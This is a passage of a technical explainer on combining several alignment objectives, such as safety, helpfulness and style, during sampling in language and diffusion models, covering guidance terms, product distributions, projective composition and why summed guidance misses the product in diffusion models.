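# Combining several alignment objectives at sampling time

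## What it means to combine objectives during sampling

Generative models produce text, images and other data by sampling from a probability distribution learned in training. Developers who want different outputs usually train the model further, for example on human judgements of its answers. Sampling-time alignment, also called inference-time or decoding-time alignment, instead corrects the model's predictions while it generates an output, without changing its weights. A developer with several aims, such as safety, helpfulness and a certain style, can compute a correction for each aim and add them up in a few lines of code. However, the result may not be a sample from the distribution the developer intended. That depends on what each correction represents and how the model samples.

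### One request, one token

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to clean a bathtub with a mixture of bleach and vinegar, which gives off chlorine gas. A safety reward is high for answers that warn against the mixture, a helpfulness reward is high for answers that tell the user what to do, and a style reward is high for short, plain wording. A reward function r(x) assigns a number to each possible output x, with higher numbers for outputs that are better by that measure. An objective is any property that a developer wants in the output, expressed either as a reward function or as a model already aligned to that property. The reference model, p_ref, is the model before the developer applies any objective.

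A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum, which gives each token a probability, and the sampler draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The token joins the text and the model moves on to the next position. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

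p(x) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · p(x_3 | x_1, x_2) · …

Four candidates for the first token of the bathtub answer, with invented numbers, show how the three objectives act on one step.

| First token | Reference model | Safety | Helpfulness | Style | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix | 50% | × 1/20 | × 2 | × 1 | 5% |
| Use | 20% | × 1 | × 2 | × 1 | 40% |
| Never | 10% | × 5 | × 1/2 | × 2 | 50% |
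| Unfortunately | 20% | × 2 | × 1/2 | × 1/4 | 5% |

The sampler multiplies along each row and then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one, though here the products already do. "Never" rises from 10% to 50%, even though the helpfulness objective lowers its probability. In practice, the software adds the log of each factor to the token's logit. For "Mix", the three logs are about −3.0, 0.7 and 0. They sum to −2.3, which cuts the token's probability to a tenth of its starting value.

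Each of these added logs is a guidance term. If the developer has a model p_i aligned to objective i, the guidance term is a difference of log-probabilities:

g_i(token) = log p_i(token | text so far) − log p_ref(token | text so far)

Summed guidance means adding the guidance terms of all objectives at every step, optionally multiplying each by a weight w_i, and sampling as usual. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar method to steer a language model away from toxic text. It takes the difference between the logits of an "expert" trained on desirable text and an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text, multiplies it by a strength α, and adds it to the logits of the base model. A token then gets a high probability only if it is likely under both the base model and the expert but not under the anti-expert. Liu, Sap and colleagues used one such pair but point out that the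 formula allows more.

### The same step in a diffusion model

Had the user asked for a poster about cleaning the bathtub, an image model might have handled the request, and most image models of this kind are diffusion models. During training, such a model sees images to which the developers have added random noise:

x_t = α_t · x_0 + σ_t · ε

Here x_0 is the clean image, ε is Gaussian noise, and the two coefficients set the amounts of each at noise level t. The network learns to predict ε from x_t. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts some of the predicted noise, usually adding a little fresh noise each time, until a clean image remains.

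The predicted noise carries a second quantity, the score. It is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the sample:

score(x, t) = ∇ log p_t(x)

where p_t is the distribution of images at noise level t. The score is a vector with one entry per pixel value, and it gives the direction in which the log-probability rises fastest. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, derive the link between the two: the best possible noise prediction equals the score multiplied by −σ_t. Removing predicted noise and following the score are, up to scale, the same move.

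For a diffusion model the guidance term is a difference of scores:

g_i(x, t) = ∇ log p_i,t(x) − ∇ log p_ref,t(x)

In the poster, the safety term might change pixels towards a closed bottle, the helpfulness term towards a readable label, and the style term towards flat colours. The sampler adds the three vectors to the reference model's score and takes its step. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, write this rule in terms of predicted noise, for a list of text conditions c_i:

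ε̂(x_t, t) = ε(x_t, t) + Σ w_i · [ε(x_t, t | c_i) − ε(x_t, t)]

The derivation assumes that the conditions are independent given the image. This means that once the image is fixed, learning that it meets one condition tells us nothing more about whether it meets another.

A third quantity makes it easier to see what the addition is supposed to achieve. The energy of an output is its negative log-probability up to a constant:

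E(x) = −log p(x) + constant, so that p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Likely outputs have low energy. The normalizing constant Z is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over every possible output, and for text or images that sum is too large to compute. Samplers can mostly avoid computing it because the score is −∇E(x), and taking the gradient removes any constant. Adding two energies multiplies the two distributions, since exp(−E_1) · exp(−E_2) = exp(−(E_1 + E_2)). Text consists of discrete tokens and has no gradient, so text samplers use differences of log-probabilities where image samplers use differences of scores.

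### Why adding rewards multiplies distributions

The factors in the table look arbitrary, but they follow from the goal that most alignment training pursues. The developer looks for a distribution π that earns a high average reward without moving far from the reference model:

maximise E_π[r_i(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ p_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model π has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over outputs sampled from π, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output is under π than under the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree everywhere and large when π often produces outputs that the reference model would almost never produce. The number β controls how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model.

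Without that price the best π puts all its probability on the single output with the highest reward, or on several if they tie, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out. With it, the solution has a simple form. Define

p_i(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(r_i(x) / β) / Z_i

where Z_i again makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r_i(x) = β · [log p_i(x) − log p_ref(x) + log Z_i]. Substitute this for the reward in the goal, and the terms in log p_ref cancel:

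E_π[r_i(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ p_ref) = β · log Z_i − β · KL(π ‖ p_i)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is optimal when the divergence is zero, that is, only when π equals p_i. So the optimum is the tilted distribution p_i, the reference model reweighted by exp(r_i / β). A small β lets the reward dominate, and a very large β brings the optimum close to the reference model. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) traces this result to work in information theory from 1966 and 1975.

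With several rewards the exponential does the rest. Adding r_1 and r_2 inside it gives exp(r_1 / β) · exp(r_2 / β), so a sum of rewards becomes a product of tilts. Each tilt equals p_i / p_ref up to a constant, and the distribution that the developer is after can be written without any reward function at all:

p_product(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · Π [p_i(x) / p_ref(x)]^(w_i)

This is the product distribution with a weight on each objective (∝ means "proportional to"). *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) derives it for a weighted sum of any number of rewards. If each reward has its own aligned model, all trained with the same reference model and β, those models are enough to compute the formula.

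The formula applies to finished outputs, but a sampler has to choose each step before the output is finished. The reward for a sentence that begins with "Use", for example, depends on how it continues. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) handles this by multiplying the model's own probabilities at each step by exp(v_t(x_t)), where the value function v_t estimates the reward that completions of an unfinished sample are likely to earn. If the value function were exact, step-by-step sampling would be exact too. For text, Liu and colleagues use a rule that requires less computation. At each token, they apply the ratio of the aligned model's probabilities to the reference model's and renormalise. They describe this as an approximation to the distribution over whole answers.

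Exponentiating a reward is only one way to turn an objective into a target distribution. For an absolute rule, such as never producing a curse word, Korbak and colleagues describe a target that gives forbidden texts zero probability and keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged.

### Reasons to combine while sampling

A developer who trains a single model on a weighted sum of rewards has to choose the weights and β beforehand, and must retrain to try others. With a sampling-time method, the developer can change these values without retraining and set them differently for each user or task. Liu and colleagues developed their realignment method so that they could try many values of β without a training run for each. Wang and colleagues add that objectives change over time, and sampling-time methods can be adjusted to match.

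Separate parts are also easier to build than their combinations. Dai and Du point out that if K attributes can each take M values, a single model of all the attributes must learn from enough of the M^K combinations, whereas a composition needs only K · M separate conditional distributions. With ten attributes of two values each, that is 20 distributions instead of 1,024 combinations. In *DExperts*, small experts can steer a much larger model whose weights the developer cannot see, because the method needs only the base model's output.

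Running an aligned model alongside the reference model doubles the time and memory needed for generation, and each additional model adds more. The models must also be accurate on kinds of samples that were rare in all of their training data, because the product of their distributions puts its probability on images that satisfy every condition together. Few images in any collection satisfy five unusual conditions at once.

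### From products of experts to guidance

Multiplying distributions to combine requirements is older than chatbots and diffusion models. Hinton (2000), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, proposed building a complicated model from many simple "experts" by multiplying their probabilities and renormalising. Each expert needs to enforce only one constraint, because other experts give low probability to outputs that break the other constraints. The journal version (Hinton, 2002) uses sentences as an example: one expert could enforce tense agreement, another number agreement between subject and verb, and a third could favour size adjectives before colour adjectives. An average of models cannot combine constraints this way, because it is never sharper than its sharpest member.

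Hinton also saw that it is hard to sample from a product of experts, a difficulty the rest of the field inherited. He describes one exact method, in which every expert generates an output independently and all of them start over until they produce the same one. As he says, this is very inefficient.

Hinton trained his experts together as parts of a single model, whereas Du, Li and Mordatch (2020) trained theirs independently in *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*. They learned one energy function per concept, such as "young", "female", "smiling" and "wavy hair" for faces, and added the energies only when generating. They sampled with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that make repeated small random moves chosen to leave the desired distribution unchanged. They could add a new concept by training one new energy function, without changing the old ones.

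Diffusion models brought the idea into wide use under the name of guidance. In 2021 Dhariwal and Nichol proposed classifier guidance, which adds to the model's score the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for the wanted label y. Bayes' rule justifies the sum:

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

Ho and Salimans, in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), dropped the separate classifier and combined the scores of a conditional and an unconditional model. This works because the difference between those two scores is the gradient of an implied classifier. Du, Durkan and colleagues, in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2023), therefore describe both kinds of guidance as products of two experts, one modeling which images are likely and the other how well an image fits the label. Summed guidance adds more terms to the same sum.

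### Three meanings of conflict

When a combination of objectives gives poor outputs, people tend to say that the objectives conflict, but they use the word for three problems with different remedies. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two of these problems, choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to approximate the right one.

Sampling error is the gap between what the sampler produces and the product distribution. Consider "Use" in the table above. Suppose half of the reference model's answers beginning with this word recommend baking soda, and the other half recommend equal parts of bleach and vinegar. The safety reward doubles the weight of the baking-soda answers and reduces the bleach answers to almost nothing, so its average factor is 1. The helpfulness reward, learned from raters who liked literal compliance, multiplies the weight of the bleach answers by 4 and reduces the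 baking-soda answers to almost nothing, so its average factor is 2. Summed guidance therefore doubles the probability of "Use", although hardly any answer beginning with that word has much weight under both rewards. Once the sampler has drawn "Use", it can only continue with an answer that one of the objectives nearly rules out. Diffusion models also have sampling error, because the summed scores at a given noise level are not the score of the noised product.

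Target error is the gap between the product distribution and what the developer wants. In the same example, the helpfulness reward learned from raters to score baking soda lower, even though it is what the user needs. A perfect sampler would reproduce that mistake, so more computation during sampling would not help. Fixing it requires changing the rewards, their weights or how they are combined.

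A trade-off exists when no available output does best on every objective. The bathtub question would not involve one if the helpfulness reward were better, because "Never mix them, baking soda works" is safe, useful and short. A question about how much gas a given quantity of bleach can release, and at what concentration it injures people, does involve one, because every figure in the answer helps both a chemistry teacher and someone who means harm. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) calls balancing such objectives, with helpfulness and harmlessness as its example, a central challenge in aligning language models. Better samplers and rewards do not remove the trade-off, so somebody has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety. A weighted sum can hide that decision. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and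 colleagues, 2026) observes that most sampling-time methods optimise a single score, so they either omit an explicit safety limit or include it as a hand-tuned penalty.

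## The product distribution and when it satisfies every objective

Developers who combine aligned models by multiplying their probability distributions use formulas that differ mainly in how many times they count the reference model. This difference can change which answer is most likely. Even the formula that counts the reference model correctly satisfies every objective only under certain conditions. Researchers at Apple stated such conditions for image models in 2025, and others have since extended them to language models.

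### Simple, anchored and weighted products

The most direct formula multiplies the aligned models and renormalises:

p_simple(x) ∝ p_1(x) · p_2(x)

Each aligned model is a reweighted version of the reference model, so this simple product includes p_ref as a factor once per objective. For two tilted distributions, it equals p_ref(x)² · exp((r_1(x) + r_2(x)) / β), up to a constant factor. Squaring p_ref favours answers with high probability under the reference model, whatever their rewards.

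The product distribution defined earlier divides out the surplus copy, which anchors it on the reference model. For two objectives at full strength it simplifies to

p_product(x) ∝ p_1(x) · p_2(x) / p_ref(x)

With a weight on each objective, collecting the powers of p_ref gives

p_weighted(x) ∝ p_ref(x)^(1 − Σ w_i) · Π p_i(x)^(w_i)

If the weights add up to one, the exponent of p_ref is zero and the formula becomes a weighted geometric mean of the aligned models, for example √(p_1 · p_2) with two weights of one half. A developer can compute this mean without running the reference model, but in the two-model example each objective acts at half strength, because the formula is equivalent to tilting p_ref by exp((r_1 + r_2) / 2β). At full strength, every weight is one and k objectives give p_ref an exponent of 1 − k, so the formula divides by the reference model's probability k − 1 times.

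Three possible answers to the bathtub question, again with invented numbers, show how much this matters.

| Answer | Reference | Safety model | Helpfulness model | Simple product | Anchored product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Follow the label" | 80% | 60% | 40% | 67% | 20% | 52% |
| Baking soda, with a warning | 10% | 35% | 30% | 29% | 70% | 35% |
| Bleach and vinegar | 10% | 5% | 30% | 4% | 10% | 13% |

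For the anchored product, the three rows are 0.60 · 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.30, 0.35 · 0.30 / 0.10 = 1.05, and 0.05 · 0.30 / 0.10 = 0.15. Dividing each by their total, 1.5, gives the percentages. Both objectives lower the probability of the bland first answer, yet the simple product gives it 67%, more than either aligned model. The anchored product gives 70% to the baking-soda answer, whose probability both objectives raise. The geometric mean shifts probabilities in the same direction as the anchored product but stays closer to the reference model, and it leaves the dangerous answer at 13%, well above the safety model's 5%.

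Dividing by p_ref may produce a result that is not a probability distribution. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, work out the condition for Gaussian distributions centred on zero. In one dimension, the weighted sum of the inverse variances must be positive. Suppose the reference model has variance 1 and two aligned models have variance 3. With both aligned models at weight 1, the sum is 1/3 + 1/3 − 1 = −1/3, so the result grows with distance from zero and no constant can normalise it. Weights of one half avoid the problem, because the sum is then 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. Rewards with an upper limit also avoid it, since they can multiply the reference probability only by a limited factor.

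### Counting an objective twice

Suppose the developer above adds the helpfulness model twice by mistake. The anchored product gives 10% to the first answer and 45% to each of the others, whereas the helpfulness model alone gives 40%, 30% and 30%, because the formula treats the second copy as new evidence. Exact duplicates are rare in practice, but objectives often overlap. For example, a safety reward and a politeness reward may both penalise insults, in which case the product applies that penalty twice.

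*Composition of Pretrained Diffusion Models* (Blohm and Garg, 2026) describes this as a failure of logic, because "A and A" should mean the same as A, but the product of a distribution with itself is its square. In a diffusion model, the effect varies from place to place. Where two scores of equal length point in the same direction, their sum is twice as long as either and pushes the sample towards high-density regions more strongly than either model would alone. Where they are at right angles, the sum is only about 1.4 times as long.

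Weights that add up to one solve the problem for exact duplicates. Statisticians call the resulting geometric mean log-linear pooling, and *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) proves that it preserves unanimity, meaning that if all sources supply the same distribution, the pool returns it. But for objectives that do not overlap, the same weights are too weak, as the geometric mean in the table shows. A developer would need to know how much the objectives overlap to choose the right weights.

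Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Steer Away from Mode Collisions*, also favour weights that add up to one, but for a different reason. They combine noise predictions that already include classifier-free guidance, and show that weights with this sum preserve the balance between the conditional and unconditional parts. Arbitrary weights change that balance, which they believe partly explains why composed images can look unrealistic. The main correction step in their method uses some negative weights, so it does not compute an average. For the prompt "a cat and a dog", which sometimes produces only one of the animals, it gives the full prompt a weight of 2 and the separate prompts "a cat" and "a dog" negative weights that add up to −1. This pushes the sampler away from images that one animal dominates.

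For yes-or-no properties, Alesiani, Warrell and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models*, state exactly what addition requires. Let p(A | x_t) be the probability that the noisy image x_t will turn into a finished image with property A. Adding the guidance terms for A and B gives the correct guidance for "A and B" if

p(A and B | x_t) = p(A | x_t) · p(B | x_t)

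Using A twice breaks this rule. If the probability of A is 0.5, the probability of "A and A" is also 0.5, but the product is 0.25. "Dog" and "animal" break it too, because every dog is an animal, so the probability of both is the probability of "dog". Alesiani and colleagues show that a developer can rewrite any logical formula over a tree of categories into an equivalent one that their rules handle exactly. "Dog and animal", for example, would become "dog".

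With a strict yes-or-no property, this kind of double counting occurs only while the image is noisy. The finished image contributes a factor of one if it has the property and zero if it lacks it, and multiplying either number by itself changes nothing. Repeating a graded reward, however, distorts the product distribution itself, as in the helpfulness example.

Logical operations other than "and" need different rules. For "A or B", Alesiani and colleagues average the guidance terms with weights that depend on the current probabilities of A and B. For "not A", they reverse the term and rescale it. They tested these rules on images of coloured digits, using a classifier to check whether each image satisfied the request. For "or" with mutually exclusive properties, 98.0% of images satisfied the request, compared with 77.0% when the weights were fixed at one half. For "and", both methods add the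 guidance terms, and both scored 80.4%. About a fifth of the "and" images therefore failed, even though the test left out impossible requests, such as a digit that is both a three and a four. Alesiani and colleagues note that the independence their rules require may hold only approximately.

Blohm and Garg instead replace the product with an operation from fuzzy logic, a form of logic in which statements can be partly true:

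p_1 ∧ p_2 = p_1 · p_2 / (p_1^λ + p_2^λ)^(1/λ)

If both distributions are the same, the result is that distribution times a constant, which normalisation removes. For large λ, the operation approaches the smaller of the two probabilities. In the bathtub example, the minimum gives 53%, 40% and 7% after normalisation. The minimum includes the reference model once, as the anchored product does, but it applies only the smaller of the two objectives' factors to each answer. The bland answer therefore remains the most probable, even though both objectives lower its probability.

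The authors compared this operation with averaging the scores on 20 pairs of prompts for Stable Diffusion, an open image model. They measured each image's similarity to whichever of its two prompts it matched less well. The mean rose from 24.4 to 25.5 on a standard similarity scale, a small gain given standard deviations of more than 2.5. Averaged scores do not double-count a repeated prompt, so the comparison also provides little evidence of how much the operation helps with overlap.

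### When a component rules out the right answer

If any aligned model assigns zero probability to an output that the reference model allows, the product distribution also assigns it zero. This is useful for enforcing a safety rule, but a problem when one of the models was never trained on the kind of output the developer wants.

*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with CLEVR, a dataset of computer-drawn scenes with simple solid shapes. One model draws a single object in the lower left corner, and another draws a single object in the upper right. The developer wants both objects in one scene. Neither model ever draws such a scene, so the simple product gives it zero probability.

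A common alternative is the Bayes composition. It treats the two models as one model under two conditions, and asks for the images that meet both:

p(x | c_1, c_2) ∝ p(x | c_1) · p(x | c_2) / p(x)

This is the anchored product with the unconditional model p(x) as the reference. If p(x) was trained only on scenes with one object, it assigns zero probability to scenes with two, so conditioning on both objects is undefined.

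Trained models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the outcome depends on how small the probabilities are relative to each other. Suppose each model includes or omits a left object and a right object independently, with a 1% chance of error on each. The following calculation combines a left-object model and a right-object model, first with a model of empty scenes as the reference, and then with the average of the two object models.

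| Scene | Left model | Right model | Empty reference | Product | Average reference | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No object | 1% | 1% | 98% | 0.01% | 1% | 49% |
| Left only | 98% | 0.01% | 1% | 1% | 49% | 1% |
| Right only | 0.01% | 98% | 1% | 1% | 49% | 1% |
| Both | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 98% | 1% | 49% |

Both object models assign the two-object scene a low probability, but the empty reference assigns it a probability a hundred times lower. Dividing by the empty reference's probability raises the scene's probability to 98%. The average reference assigns the scene the same probability as the object models do, so dividing by it does not favour the scene over an empty one. With three locations and three object models, the same calculation gives the empty scene a probability of about 99%.

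Bradley and colleagues found the same pattern with trained diffusion models. They tried to combine up to nine object locations in three settings:

- **Setting A:** each model draws one object at its own location, and the reference model draws empty scenes. The combination worked for several objects, and the images then got worse as the number grew.
- **Setting B:** the object models are the same, but the reference is the unconditional model, which draws one object at a random location. The combination failed entirely, and requests for many objects often produced none.
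- **Setting C:** each model draws an object at its own location plus zero to four others at random places, and the reference draws one to five objects at random places. The combination could produce more than five objects, which no component had seen in training, though large numbers led to visible flaws.

Settings A and B differ only in the reference distribution, so the models of the separate objects cannot explain the difference in their results. Bradley and colleagues also analyse a simplified version of B mathematically. Each of n models sets a different number in a list of n to 1, and the developer wants all of them to be 1. Among lists whose numbers are all equal, the Bayes composition peaks where each number is 1/n. With an all-zero reference, the peak is at 1. The Bayes composition's mistake is in the product distribution, so it is a target error.

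### Projective composition

Saying that setting A works and B does not requires a definition of success. Bradley and colleagues argue that success cannot be defined from the component distributions alone, because the developer must also specify which aspect of each component to keep. When combining dog photographs with oil paintings, for example, the developer would keep the subject of the photographs and the style of the paintings.

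They express each aspect as a function Π_i that extracts it from an output. A distribution p̂ is a projective composition of the models p_i if

Π_i(x) has the same distribution under p̂ as under p_i, for every i.

In the dog example, the combined images must have the same distribution of subjects as the dog photographs and the same distribution of styles as the oil paintings. The definition allows images that no component could have produced. It includes no method for constructing such a distribution, and for some choices of aspects none exists.

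The anchored product is a projective composition if the components meet a condition that Bradley and colleagues call factorized conditionals. It must be possible to divide the coordinates of the output, such as the pixels of an image, into separate groups, one for each objective and one for the rest, so that:

1. each aligned model changes only its own group, and follows the reference model everywhere else;
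2. in each aligned model, its own group is independent of all other coordinates;
3. in the reference model, all the groups are independent of one another.

Such a model can generate an image by drawing one from the reference model and then overwriting its own group of pixels.

*Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) applies the condition to language models, with text positions in place of pixels. In its simplest example, the reference model copies a string of letters, one expert copies it but replaces every A with B, and another replaces every C with D. The experts change different positions, and in an experiment the combined model made both replacements without error.

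Bradley and colleagues prove that under this condition the anchored product is correct and that summed guidance samples from it. The first half takes a few lines. Let a be the group of the first objective, b the group of the second, and m the rest:

p_ref(x) = p_ref(a) · p_ref(b) · p_ref(m)

p_1(x) = p_1(a) · p_ref(b) · p_ref(m)

p_2(x) = p_ref(a) · p_2(b) · p_ref(m)

p_1(x) · p_2(x) / p_ref(x) = p_1(a) · p_2(b) · p_ref(m)

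Every surplus factor cancels, so group a follows the first aligned model, group b follows the second, and the rest follows the reference model. The simple product would keep p_ref(a), p_ref(b) and a second copy of p_ref(m), which would distort all three groups.

The second half of the proof concerns sampling. A diffusion model adds noise to each pixel independently, so groups that are independent in clean images remain independent in noisy ones. The cancellation therefore holds at every noise level, and the summed scores are exactly the scores of the noised product. The developer does not need to know where the groups are, because the formula does not use their locations.

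Setting A roughly meets the condition, since each model differs from the empty scene only around its own location. Shadows and objects that block the view of others violate it slightly, and these violations add up as the scene gains objects. Setting B does not meet it, because each scene has exactly one object. An object on the left means there is none on the right, so the groups depend on each other in the reference model.

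Setting C also uses an unconditional reference, but its scenes are cluttered, so adding or removing one object makes little difference. Bradley and colleagues calculate the size of this difference for a simplified case in which each of n locations contains an object with probability q. The mean squared relative difference between the unconditional model and an ideal independent reference is (1 − q) / (nq). For q = 0.3, it is 0.26 with nine locations and 0.02 with a hundred. They suggest that this is why the Bayes composition often works for text-to-image models, whose training images contain many different things.

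The condition is still demanding. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) applies a similar condition to a single model that receives several conditioning inputs at once, and calls it "quite strong".

### From pixels to features

"Oil painting" changes nearly every pixel, so no division of the pixels separates it from "dog". A division may still exist among more abstract features, such as brushwork and subject. Bradley and colleagues prove that the product is correct if some smooth, invertible transformation turns images into features that meet the condition. The ordinary anchored product is then a projective composition with respect to those features, even if nobody knows or computes the transformation.

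The anchored product p_1 · p_2 / p_ref gives the same result whether the developer changes coordinates before or after combining the models. Changing coordinates stretches some regions of the space and compresses others, which multiplies every probability density by a correction factor. The exponents in the anchored product add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the factor appears exactly once, as it should for any density. In the simple product the factor appears twice, so the result depends on which coordinates the developer uses.

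The extension guarantees that the product is correct but not that a diffusion model can sample from it. The sampler adds and removes noise pixel by pixel. A general transformation makes noise that is independent across pixels dependent across features, so the cancellation that holds for clean images fails for noisy ones. The cancellation still holds for noisy images if the transformation is orthogonal (a rotation or reflection), because the distribution of Gaussian noise then stays the same.

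Bradley and colleagues use coloured objects to show that sampling can fail even when the product is correct. Yellow objects differ from the grey background mainly in the blue colour channel. Blue, cyan and magenta objects leave that channel close to the background, and yellow combined successfully with all three. It failed to combine with red, green, brown and grey. According to the feature theorem, all of these pairs have a correct product, since a linear transformation can separate the colours. But for the four pairs that failed, neither the standard sampler nor a more elaborate one that adds correction steps at each noise level reached that product.

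Other pairs of concepts have no separate features. When Bradley and colleagues combined "photo of a dog" with "photo of a horse" in the image model SDXL, the results were strange, because both prompts determine the subject of the picture. "Photo of a dog" combined well with "photo, with red hat", which leaves the subject open. These examples are individual pictures, not success rates, but they fit earlier reports. In Liu and colleagues' work on composable diffusion, "a bird" did not combine with "a flower", whereas prompts that placed objects in different parts of the scene often succeeded.

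Soiffer and colleagues tested more directly whether it matters that objects occupy separate regions, using generated pictures of rooms. A couch and a framed painting occupy different parts of the picture, while a couch and a coffee table occupy the same area of floor. When a quarter of the reference model's training pictures contained both objects, ordinary summed guidance usually produced the couch with the painting, though it sometimes left one out. It often failed to produce the couch with the table, and distorted the furniture. When fewer than 2% of the training pictures contained both objects, the couch or the painting frequently appeared without the other, and the couch and table never appeared together. The theorem assumes that the models' scores are exact, which is unrealistic for combinations that are rare in training.

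Factorized conditionals are sufficient but not necessary for a correct combination. Soiffer and colleagues describe an example from biology in which one treatment changes a quantity u and another changes how a second quantity v responds to u. The two quantities depend on each other, so the condition fails. The anchored product is still p_1(u) · p_2(v | u), which is exactly the combined effect if the treatments act independently. The overall distribution of v may then match neither component, in which case the product is not a projective composition for v, though it is still the correct result for the experimenter.

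Kumar and colleagues' second theorem relaxes the condition in another way, by letting the positions where an expert acts depend on the text so far. For example, a proof may need one trigonometric identity at one step and a different one later. The combination is correct as long as at most one expert differs from the reference model at each step. Every other expert's ratio to the reference model is then one, so the combined model samples from the active expert's distribution.

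### Safety, helpfulness and style

The theorems concern images, letters and mathematical skills, so applying these results to safety, helpfulness and style is an inference. Whether they apply depends on whether the three objectives act on separate features of an answer.

For a harmless request, the objectives plausibly affect separate aspects of the answer. If someone asks how to descale a kettle, nearly every answer is safe, so the safety model barely differs from the reference model and its guidance term is close to zero. Helpfulness mostly affects which steps the answer contains, and style affects their wording. The separation is incomplete, because a preference for short answers can remove a useful step, but the objectives are more like "dog" and "red hat" than "dog" and "horse".

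For a harmful request, safety and helpfulness act on the same feature. Suppose the reference model includes the figures in 50% of its answers to the earlier question about how much gas a given quantity of bleach can release, while the safety model includes them in 5% and the helpfulness model in 95%. No distribution can include them in both 5% and 95% of answers, so no projective composition exists for this feature. The anchored product gives 0.05 · 0.95 / 0.50 = 0.095 for answers with the figures and 0.95 · 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.095 for answers without them. After normalisation, both have a probability of 50%. The two guidance terms cancel, so the system includes the figures as often as the reference model does. The trade-off between safety and helpfulness is therefore set by arithmetic that the developer may never have examined.

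Style is harder to classify. Refusals tend to have a formal, apologetic tone, so tone and content probably depend on each other in the reference model whenever a refusal is likely, which would violate the third part of the condition. A style objective that favours a casual tone could then unintentionally make refusals less likely, and one that favours brevity could remove warnings.

Research on the internals of language models offers some indirect support. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) finds no directions in a model's weights or activations that affect safety alone. Directions that strongly influenced behaviour increased both usefulness and harmfulness, and harmful and useful prompts activated overlapping regions. This does not rule out separate features in the theorem's sense, because the theorem allows any smooth, invertible transformation, not just linear ones. For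 style, the closest evidence concerns the language of a text, which is only a loose analogy. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that in the middle layers of several models, features that respond to harmful content become more entangled with language identity, while those for harmless content largely separate from it. This pattern matches the inference that the objectives are easiest to separate when the request is harmless.

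In their experiments with a full language model, Kumar and colleagues combined Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, with one version trained for mathematics and another for coding. These two objectives should be easier to separate than safety and helpfulness.

| Test | Reference | Coding expert | Mathematics expert | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 16.3 | 16.7 | 25.5 | 24.2 |
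| HumanEval+ (coding) | 3.7 | 24.4 | 13.4 | 30.5 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 33.9 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 39.4 |

The combined model beat the coding expert at coding but scored nine points below the mathematics expert on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. If the coding expert had matched the reference model on those problems, as the condition requires, the combination would have preserved the mathematics expert's score. When the researchers combined more than two experts, the quality of the text fell sharply, which they attribute to unstable behaviour around the end of the answer. Every expert influences when the answer stops, whatever its subject, and the same would be true of experts for safety, helpfulness and style.

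## Why summed guidance misses the product in diffusion models

The product distribution describes finished images, but a diffusion sampler spends nearly all its steps on noisy ones. To sample from the product, it needs the product's score at every noise level. Summing the guidance terms gives the correct score for finished images but usually the wrong one for noisy images. The samples can therefore miss the product even if every component model is perfect.

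### Multiplying before and after adding noise

Suppose a poster contains one warning sign, which can be on the left, in the middle or on the right. The reference model uses each position equally often. One aligned model uses only the left and the middle, each half of the time, and another uses only the middle and the right. Their product always puts the sign in the middle. Noise then leaves the sign in place half of the time and otherwise moves it to one of the other two positions at random.

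| Order of operations | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply, then add noise | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Add noise, then multiply | 2/7 | 3/7 | 2/7 |

With noise, the first aligned model has probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4, and the second has 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8. Multiplying them position by position gives the ratio 6 : 9 : 6, which is the second row. The reference model stays uniform, so dividing by it doesn't change the ratio. A diffusion sampler needs the distribution in the first row, but combining separately trained models gives the one in the second.

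Du and colleagues identified this problem for diffusion models in 2023. Let q(x_t | x_0) be the probability density that a clean image x_0 turns into the noisy image x_t. For two objectives at full strength, the sampler needs

∇ log ∫ [p_1(x_0) · p_2(x_0) / p_ref(x_0)] · q(x_t | x_0) dx_0

whereas summed guidance supplies

∇ log ∫ p_1(x_0) · q(x_t | x_0) dx_0 + ∇ log ∫ p_2(x_0) · q(x_t | x_0) dx_0 − ∇ log ∫ p_ref(x_0) · q(x_t | x_0) dx_0

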